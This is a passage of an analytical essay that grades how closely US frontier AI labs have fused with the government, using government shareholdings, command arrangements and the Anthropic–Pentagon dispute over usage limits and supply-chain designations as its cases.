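Los Alamos in the Second World War is the obvious case of soldiers directing civilian scientists, but even there the scientists remained civilians. General Groves first planned to make them officers, and Robert Oppenheimer, whom he had chosen to direct the laboratory, was willing to become a lieutenant colonel. But Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected that research would suffer under military discipline. Groves agreed that the laboratory would be civilian at first and become military later, when the work was more dangerous. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign the day the laboratory became military, which it never did.

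The University of California employed the scientists under contract, so Los Alamos resembled other contract research on paper. In practice, Groves had most of the powers of a chief executive. He answered to a small committee of senior officers and government science officials. He set the goal, pressed the deadlines, picked the director, and controlled the site, the budget and contact with the outside world, including the mail. Oppenheimer ran the research within those limits, and in 1944 he reorganized much of the laboratory around a new bomb design.

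Groves also controlled the vetting. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared despite security officers' doubts, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Rossi Lomanitz, a young Berkeley physicist whose politics worried the same officers, lost his draft deferment that year and ended up in the Army. When one authority can decide who works and what they work on, the staff and command tests give the same result, which is probably why people confuse them.

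Even so, Groves did not get everything he wanted. He disliked Oppenheimer's open seminars, where scientists discussed one another's secret work, but tolerated them. He wanted to intern the physicist Leo Szilard as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb. The laboratory would still score 3 on both tests, because no scientist or university could overrule Groves on the purpose of the work.

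An AI project under joint command would produce recognizable records. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a project under direct government control, technical teams would report to a board and named officials at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Training could move to its next stage only after the leaders accepted a case that it was safe, and both the leaders and the technical staff could call an emergency halt. For urgent warnings, she borrows from CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

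The arrangements of 2024–2026 contain nothing similar. The labs brief the Department of Defense, but no published term requires them to wait for its approval before starting the next stage of training. The closest equivalent is a working group that OpenAI said in March 2026 the department planned to convene, with leaders from the labs, the cloud companies and the department's policy and operations staff. OpenAI described it as a forum for dialogue. Such a forum would score 1 on command, or 2 if it began to set priorities for what the labs train.

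### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body whose name suggests command. It will coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff.

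"Force" in the Super Intelligence Force's title does not refer to troops, and "super intelligence" does not indicate its powers. An executive order five days earlier had directed agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

The body's main task is to write a report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The report will recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI and review how agencies learn of breaches and other failures. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media accounts of a charter under which the body would also study whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. This suggests that the body cannot already order labs to hand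 over such information.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out that Trump has not said what powers the group will have. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, and he compared it with the risk models that banks worked out with their regulators. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. Her objection supports the view that the group has no authority of its own over the labs. A president can tell his officials to coordinate, but he can't give them new power over private companies by announcing it on social media.

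The officials still have the powers of their regular jobs, though. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from a company and sue it. Michael helps decide which models the Pentagon uses. The reported members also include Hegseth, who ordered the designation of Anthropic. If they agree in a meeting on what they want from a lab, each can press for it separately, and the lab may find their combined requests much harder to turn down than a request from one agency. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which issued the only known order that took a frontier model off the market.

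No lab executive appears on the reported list of members, and no known document gives the group authority to direct a lab's staff or work. The group scores 0 on command for now, with some uncertainty because the White House has released few details. The score would change if an order let Clayton tell Commerce when to restrict a model, because the group could then stop a release through a department that already has the means to do so.

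## Government shareholdings

A government can also gain a say in a company by owning part of it. In 2025 the US government acquired 433.3 million shares of the chipmaker Intel and a single share of US Steel. The single share gives it more control, because a government's power over a company depends on whether it can vote as it likes, appoint directors, see internal information, or block a sale or a move abroad. The size of the stake mostly determines how much money the government can make.

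The grades for this test therefore depend on rights:

- **Grade 0:** the government has no shares in the lab and no right to acquire any.
- **Grade 1:** a public fund holds shares like any other investor, and officials have no say through them.
- **Grade 2:** the government has a stake of its own, perhaps with votes or a board seat, but the lab can go ahead over its objection.
- **Grade 3:** the government's shares let it choose the lab's leaders or block major decisions, such as a sale, a relocation or the release of a model.

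Lockheed Martin scores 1. The retirement plan for federal employees owns some of its stock through an index fund, and the law forbids officials to vote those shares. A stake that the government negotiates with one company is closer to fusion, even if it is passive.

### Intel and US Steel

The Commerce Department acquired a stake in Intel in August 2025 by converting $8.9 billion of federal support that Intel had not yet received into shares. According to Intel's announcement on Business Wire, the government owns 9.9 percent of the company but has no board seat or information rights, and it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. The government can also sell its shares, which Intel registered for possible resale two weeks after the deal (Intel 2025).

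The agreement does give the government some influence over a sale of Intel's foundry business (the part that makes chips for other companies). It includes a warrant, or right to buy, for roughly another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of the foundry. *Wall Street Journal* figures in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the original stake at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, or about $95 a share. At the October price, the government could pay $4.8 billion for 240.5 million new shares worth nearly $23 billion, a gain of about $18 billion that would come largely at the other shareholders' expense. Intel could still sell the foundry, so the stake scores 2, but that expense would give its board a reason to hesitate.

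The US government holds a single "golden share" in US Steel, which the company granted in June 2025 to win approval for its takeover by Nippon Steel of Japan. The share lets the president veto moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, or closing certain plants early. The government can also appoint one independent director, whereas the AI labs themselves chose the former officials on their boards.

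The administration soon used this power. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would use the golden share to block it. The share scores 3. At a frontier lab, a similar share could cover the sale of the company, the location of its data centers or the publication of its weights. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that it is unclear whether officials would seek such an arrangement with AI companies.

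### MP Materials and China's special shares

The Department of Defense both invests in and guarantees the sales of MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, which it can convert to common shares, and received a ten-year warrant. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says* puts the department's holding at about 15 percent if it converts the stock and exercises the warrant.

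The purchase commitments probably matter more than the shares. The department guarantees MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. It has also promised that there will be buyers for the whole output of a new magnet factory for ten years. The factory's finances depend on those promises, so MP Materials would have reason to listen to the department even if the department owned no stock. The shareholding scores 2, and an assessment should record the dependence under exclusivity.

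If the Pentagon bought stock in a lab and also guaranteed payment for a large block of computing power over ten years, the guarantee might influence the lab's plans far more than its shareholder votes would.

In China, state funds have taken stakes of about 1 percent in the operating subsidiaries of some technology companies. Weibo, a social media company, disclosed the terms of one such stake in its annual reports to US regulators. In 2020 a state fund paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 1 percent of a Weibo subsidiary. The fund can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing, so the holding scores 3 despite its small size.

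ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models, gave a state-backed company 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary and one of three board seats in 2021. It has not disclosed any veto like the one at Weibo, so the known terms score 2. Such a veto would have more effect at an AI developer than at Weibo, because a language model's answers are the product. Beijing can already regulate content without owning shares, but a director hears about plans earlier than a regulator does.

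### European defense companies

Several European governments have held shares in their largest defense companies for decades.

| Company | Government holding | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Thales (France) | About a quarter of the shares and a third of the votes, plus a special share | Proposes several directors; can block other investors from building large stakes, and the sale of certain strategic assets |
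| Leonardo (Italy) | About 30 percent | Proposes the candidates who usually fill most of the board |
| BAE Systems (Britain) | One special share worth £1 | Must agree to any change in the rules that limit foreign shareholdings and require a British chief executive |

All three companies score 3 on this test, but they still operate as commercial businesses. Private investors own most of their stock, and they compete for orders from many governments. BAE Systems sells more to the United States than to Britain. Thales also makes bank cards and passport systems, and Leonardo sells helicopters to civilian operators. Their home governments approve their arms exports, as the US government does for Lockheed Martin, but those governments buy weapons from them through contracts and sometimes choose a competitor.

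A critic could argue that a government that picks the chief executive hardly needs a formal veto over products. Leonardo is the best example, since in 2023 the Italian government chose a former minister, Roberto Cingolani, to run it. He would pay attention to what the government wanted, but he also had to satisfy investors who owned about 70 percent of the company and customers abroad who could buy elsewhere.

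Anyone giving a score of 3 should therefore note which decisions the shares control. The UK government's special share in BAE keeps the company British but doesn't let ministers decide what it develops. A special share in a lab would be much stronger evidence of fusion if it covered decisions about training, custody of the weights or who may use a model.

### The labs' shareholders

No defense partnership of 2024–2025 appears to have given the US government stock in a frontier lab. The award notices for the four prototype agreements mention money and work but no shares. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, based on a Cato Institute count, names chip, steel and mining companies but no frontier lab. The *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 deals by October 2026, and those it described were mainly in chips, materials and quantum computing. The American labs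 therefore score 0 for US government shareholdings.

Foreign governments have already invested in frontier labs. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI and became a significant minority shareholder. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX has invested in Anthropic. None of them is known to have a veto over a lab. Few people would conclude from this that xAI has fused with the Saudi state, and a similar US government stake should not count as stronger evidence of fusion just because it is American.

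### OpenAI's 5 percent proposal

On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters about an idea in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" that develop AI. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the White House had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. So the talks began before OpenAI's June 2025 defense award, but they did not produce a stake.

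The Financial Times published more details on July 2. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer give 5 percent of its equity to a national fund. The proposal was based on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation. The talks were at an early stage, the other labs had not indicated they would take part, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress.

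The published accounts don't specify any voting rights. Ordinary shares would carry at most 5 percent of the votes, and fewer at Meta and Google, whose founders hold stock with extra votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, so the fund could not choose any without a change in the company's rules. The holding would score 2 if officials ran the fund, and 1 if independent managers ran it and officials could not instruct them. It would score 3 only if it came with a special right, such as the government's veto at US Steel.

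In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a very different fund, which would hold 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies. Half the votes is enough to defeat any proposal that needs a majority of shareholders, so his plan would score 3. Trump did not reject either idea and said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics.

Even non-voting shares could change how the government behaves. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit a release. It would lose money by delaying a profitable model, so the stake might weaken oversight more than it strengthened control. If the government owned part of only one lab, it would also have a reason to treat competitors more harshly. Altman's plan to include every leading lab would reduce that bias, but the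 government would still have a financial reason not to delay releases.

OpenAI also had reasons to seek goodwill. It had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request less than a week earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without approval. That warning makes a score of 3 on release more plausible for GPT-5.6, though it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had ignored it. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to gain favor. Altman had discussed sharing AI profits with the public long before the delay, so the offer could reflect both that idea and a wish for goodwill.

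By early December 2026, no frontier lab was known to have given the government any shares. OpenAI's valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. In October, Anthropic announced that it would put a 5 percent stake in a public benefit fund, but the government would get no part of it. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It could receive another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares, at the board's discretion, each time Anthropic's value rose by half. Shareholders still had to approve the fund.

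### Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the White House helped restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, although the government owned no stake in the company. Huang had resigned on November 12 after acknowledging an affair with a technology executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. He later said he did not believe she was an intelligence asset, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

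Nvidia's board at first rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Vice President Vance then urged directors over a weekend to reinstate him, while Trump publicly called for his return. Trump also dialed into a board meeting, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

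Trump had a motive to exaggerate his part, and the directors had commercial reasons to want Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 percent that day. But the directors already knew Huang's value to the company when they turned him down. Nvidia said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident he posed no national security risk.

Only the government could give that assurance with authority, and the board would have found it very hard to reappoint Huang if officials had called him a risk. The government also had leverage because it decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Nvidia had earlier agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from some of those sales in exchange for export licenses. So a government can influence the choice of a chief executive without owning shares. If Nvidia were a frontier lab, the episode would score 0 on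 shareholding but could score 3 on staff if the directors believed they had to comply.

Trump also put pressure on Intel over its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, before the government had a stake in the company. In August 2025, he called for Tan to resign over his past ties to China. Later that month, Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10 percent of Intel, and Tan kept his job.

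Trump has since considered a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports that he had not raised it with the company, and that it was unclear how the government would acquire the stake because Nvidia had no federal grants comparable to Intel's to convert into shares. A passive holding like the one in Intel would add little to the influence he had just used. A golden share with a veto over the chief executive would make that influence a legal right that later presidents could also use.

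## Whether the lab can refuse

Nvidia's directors turned Jensen Huang down, then took him back after the White House intervened. Outsiders can't tell whether the board could have held out. A sustained refusal is better evidence, because the government then has to show what it can do in response. Anthropic refused the Department of Defense in February 2026 and did not back down.

An ordinary vendor that declines the government's terms loses the sale. Textron, for example, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016 and went on selling helicopters to the military. A fused lab either can't decline or faces consequences well beyond the lost sale.

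The government does exclude some firms from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years, but the grounds are misconduct such as fraud or serious failures on past work. Turning down a contract term isn't one of them. The grades therefore depend on whether the lab may lawfully refuse and what refusal costs:

- **Grade 0:** the lab can decline or stop at any time and loses at most the sale.
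- **Grade 1:** the lab must finish work it has agreed to and accept most rated orders for products it already sells. It may decline new work or new uses, and then loses only that customer's business.
- **Grade 2:** the lab may refuse, but the government's response also damages its business with others. The lab can survive this.
- **Grade 3:** the law compels the lab to comply, or refusal would put it out of business.

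### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, after signing its July agreement, Anthropic began discussing with the department how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

Anthropic's rules for military users were already looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control.

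On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as allowing no usage limits beyond those in statute. The department also wanted access to new models within 30 days of their public release.

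Under the clause, the law determines which uses are acceptable, rather than the vendor's policy, and day to day the department's own lawyers interpret that law. Large customers often set standard terms, and a vendor that dislikes them can sell elsewhere, so the clause alone is grade 1.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. This is a claim about the product, and manufacturers often warn customers against unsafe uses. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A company has no special authority on such questions of public policy, though it may know better than officials how much its model can piece together from scattered data.

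### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

He threatened two responses if Anthropic refused. He could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he could invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

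At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

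Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have done the most damage. Anthropic's cloud suppliers also work for the military, so if the department had enforced the order as written, Anthropic might have been unable to run Claude for anyone.

The department completed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk memorandum behind them, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. His email suggests that he still thought a contract could settle the dispute.

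The dispute soon affected other companies. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

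### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and a different court handled each designation. News accounts often refer to "the designation" as if there were only one, which makes the later rulings look more contradictory than they are.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
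| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation on March 26, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She read § 3252 as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and the record contained no specific reason to suspect that it would sabotage its own model.

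She also found procedural failures. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he merely asserted that they would not. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic.

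On free speech, Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The California court distinguished the government's contractual power from its sovereign power. Officials have more latitude when they choose whom to do business with than when they regulate the public. This distinction is close to the one between grades 1 and 2. The measures against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract, and their public tone seemed meant to deter other companies. Judge Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

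The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of managing military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

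Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic had shaped how Claude worked by training it not to perform certain tasks, and the majority read § 4713 as covering this whatever the company's motive. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

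The two courts seem to disagree about the facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could enforce its military usage policy only through its contract, while the D.C. majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. Both can be partly right, because Claude Gov also went through safety training, and training can make any model refuse a task. But the evidence of actual refusals was weak. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had already resolved the cases the majority cited.

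The rulings are compatible on the statutes because the D.C. majority accepted that Judge Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, but held that § 4713 doesn't require one. They conflict on the First Amendment. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, whereas Katsas found that they had excluded the company for refusing a contract term they considered essential.

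This conflict matters for other labs. If Judge Lin is right, a lab that refused quietly might have lost only the sale. But if Katsas is right, refusing was enough to lose more than that, so the ruling that clears the government of retaliation also gives it more power over the next lab that refuses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that a contractor would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

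The National Law Review summary also warns that the majority's reading could cover standard commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. No court has yet extended it that far.

The surviving ban is narrower than Hegseth's original order. It stops contractors from supplying or using Claude "as part of the performance of" a defense contract, but not from buying it for unrelated work. This distinction is hard to apply when a contractor runs its accounts on software that contains Claude, or shares staff between military and civilian projects. Some firms may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that the government conceded it had no authority to impose.

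On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling on the supply chain label. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also warned that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by then.

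### Should a supplier have a veto?

Elected leaders and military commanders, unlike a software company, are accountable for how the country fights. If Congress permits an operation and a commander orders it, a supplier that can stop it has taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are also imprecise, so under Anthropic's policy the department could not be sure how the company would interpret them in an emergency. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

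The government's best evidence is Michael's declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't reasonably wait for a vendor's approval. But the record contains no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and an offer to grant exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban. Even Lawfare, a legal publication that found serious faults in Hegseth's actions, accepted that there were some concerns about Anthropic's reliability as the vendor of Claude.

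Anthropic answers that a company may choose what it sells. The department can set its terms, the company can decline them, and the department can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. A supplier that says in advance what it will not support, and then helps its customer leave, has limited what its own product will do. It has not vetoed an operation, because the government can still carry it out by other means.

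This answer is convincing for direct sales, but less so for subcontracting. If a missile manufacturer built Claude into its software, the disputed limits could apply to a weapon again, so the department has a reasonable interest in what its contractors use for defense work. That interest supports banning Claude from weapons systems, but it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for payroll or ordering the Treasury to stop using it.

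The government's description of Anthropic's limits has also widened. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic prohibits battlefield management and weapons development. The court record from the winter shows only two limits still in dispute, and neither was that broad. Michael may have been referring to an earlier policy or to the terms for ordinary customers. He also said the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses, a narrower claim than its October announcement that it had stopped using the company's products.

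### Could the Defense Production Act have compelled Anthropic?

The administration dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act when it chose the ban instead, so no court has ruled on it. Judge Lin counted the threat against the government because a company can't easily be both essential to national security and too dangerous to use. But officials could renew the threat, and its strength would depend on what they ordered the lab to do.

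The easier demand to justify is for the same model without the two usage limits. Title I of the Act covers any person the president finds capable of performing a defense contract, and it lets him allocate services as well as materials, on conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Read broadly, these powers could let him require the lab to supply Claude on the government's terms.

Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is part of its regular terms of sale, which a supplier may insist on, because its policy for the department had always contained both limits. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, because otherwise any company could escape the Act by adding a clause to its contract. Lawyers can reasonably disagree, since the Act is usually applied to physical goods that come with few conditions on how the military uses them.

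An order forcing Anthropic to change its terms would also have had less practical effect than it seems. The department already had copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't monitor, so the order would mainly have determined whether a use Anthropic had forbidden broke the contract.

The government would find it much harder to defend an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. A model with different trained behavior is arguably a new product, and a rated order can't normally demand a product the company doesn't already sell. The government would point out that Anthropic already makes a special version for national security agencies and could clearly make another, but being able to make a product is not the same as already selling it. Anthropic could also claim that the order compelled speech, since training involves choices about what a model will say. Courts have not settled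 how far that argument goes.

The government would also face a practical obstacle, because the Act excludes contracts of employment. The president could order the company to do the work but could not use this power to make its engineers stay. Retraining a frontier model takes skilled people, and many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its position on safety. Officials might get a model that no one had tried very hard to improve, and they could use another lab's model much sooner.

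The most direct power in the 1950 Act let the government requisition property for defense, but Congress allowed that title to lapse in 1953. If a court still upheld an order to retrain a general model, every lab subject to it would score 3 on refusal, and probably 3 on research and release.

### What OpenAI agreed to on the same day

OpenAI signed its classified-network agreement on February 27, the day of the ban. The company said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those a "social credit" system would make. The contract language OpenAI published works differently from the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract over, though OpenAI's first two limits sound similar.

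That language lets the department use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it applies the same standard to other high-stakes decisions. Department policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force and requires senior officials to approve some designs, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that passed that review could satisfy OpenAI's clause and still violate Anthropic's limit.

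A limit tied to department policy would normally weaken if the department relaxed the policy. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published clause supports this reading because it names the January 2023 version of the weapons directive, but the outcome of a dispute would depend on the agreement's full text.

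The surveillance language that the parties added days later covers only intentional surveillance of Americans. One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and OpenAI's wording does not clearly cover that.

To enforce its limits, OpenAI relies on its classifiers, its cleared staff and its right to terminate the contract. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company was losing, so his view needs independent support.

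The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic as a risk because it could build its restrictions into the model. OpenAI presents technical enforcement as the strength of its agreement, but a classifier that blocks a military request is also a built-in restriction. OpenAI is safer than Anthropic because the department accepted its safeguards, but the statute does not exempt them. If OpenAI and the department later disagreed about a blocked request, the department could apply the majority's reasoning to OpenAI.

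The department may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they largely follow existing law and leave the final interpretation to officials, so they don't give the vendor the veto Hegseth said he opposed. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which may also explain the decision. Either way, OpenAI negotiated some protection, so its known terms score 1 on refusal. That score is uncertain because OpenAI has not yet refused a military use under this agreement.

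### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic kept both limits. The department didn't get the terms it wanted or a retrained Claude, and it had to find other suppliers. Anthropic's revenue grew several times over in 2026, and civilian agencies continued to use its models under a new GSA agreement. It listed its shares on Nasdaq at $83 on November 19, and they closed that day at $97.17. A company fused with the state could hardly have refused the Pentagon and then gone public on its own terms nine months later.

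The courts disagreed about what this success showed. The D.C. majority doubted that the designation had done much reputational harm, pointing to reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion. Judge Lin gave little weight to growth after March 26, because her own order had by then suspended most of the measures. She has the better argument on this point, since growth under a court's protection doesn't show what the full ban would have done. Nor does it show that Anthropic lost nothing by refusing. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters, notes that Anthropic still claims billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed.

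Anthropic scores 2 on refusal. It could lawfully refuse, but the government's response extended to other agencies and other companies' contracts, and part of it remains in force. Hegseth's original order would have justified a 3 if he had been able to enforce it against Anthropic's cloud suppliers, but the government's later concession and the court's injunction keep the score at 2. Harris and Cho also say the measures might discourage innovation at other AI companies.

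By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Some may have accepted that phrase willingly, and nobody can tell from their signatures how much Anthropic's treatment influenced them. Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse because it had so little government revenue. xAI could find it much harder to refuse a military use of Grok, because a designation might also cover the rocket launches and satellite services that SpaceX sells to the department.

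## Combining the tests and grading the partnerships

Anthropic scores 2 on refusal, 1 on custody and 0 on shareholding. None of those grades alone shows whether the company has fused with the state, so a reader needs a rule for combining them. American courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a company is an arm of a government. Their decision can determine whether anyone may sue the company, whether a payment to its managers counts as bribing an official, or whether a state may tax it.

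### How courts decide

In *Filler v. Hanvit Bank* (Second Circuit, 2004), investors sued two Korean banks for their alleged part in a fraud at a Belgian software company. The banks claimed the immunity that American law gives foreign states. Korea's deposit insurer had rescued both banks and owned 80 percent of one and, through a holding company, all of the other.

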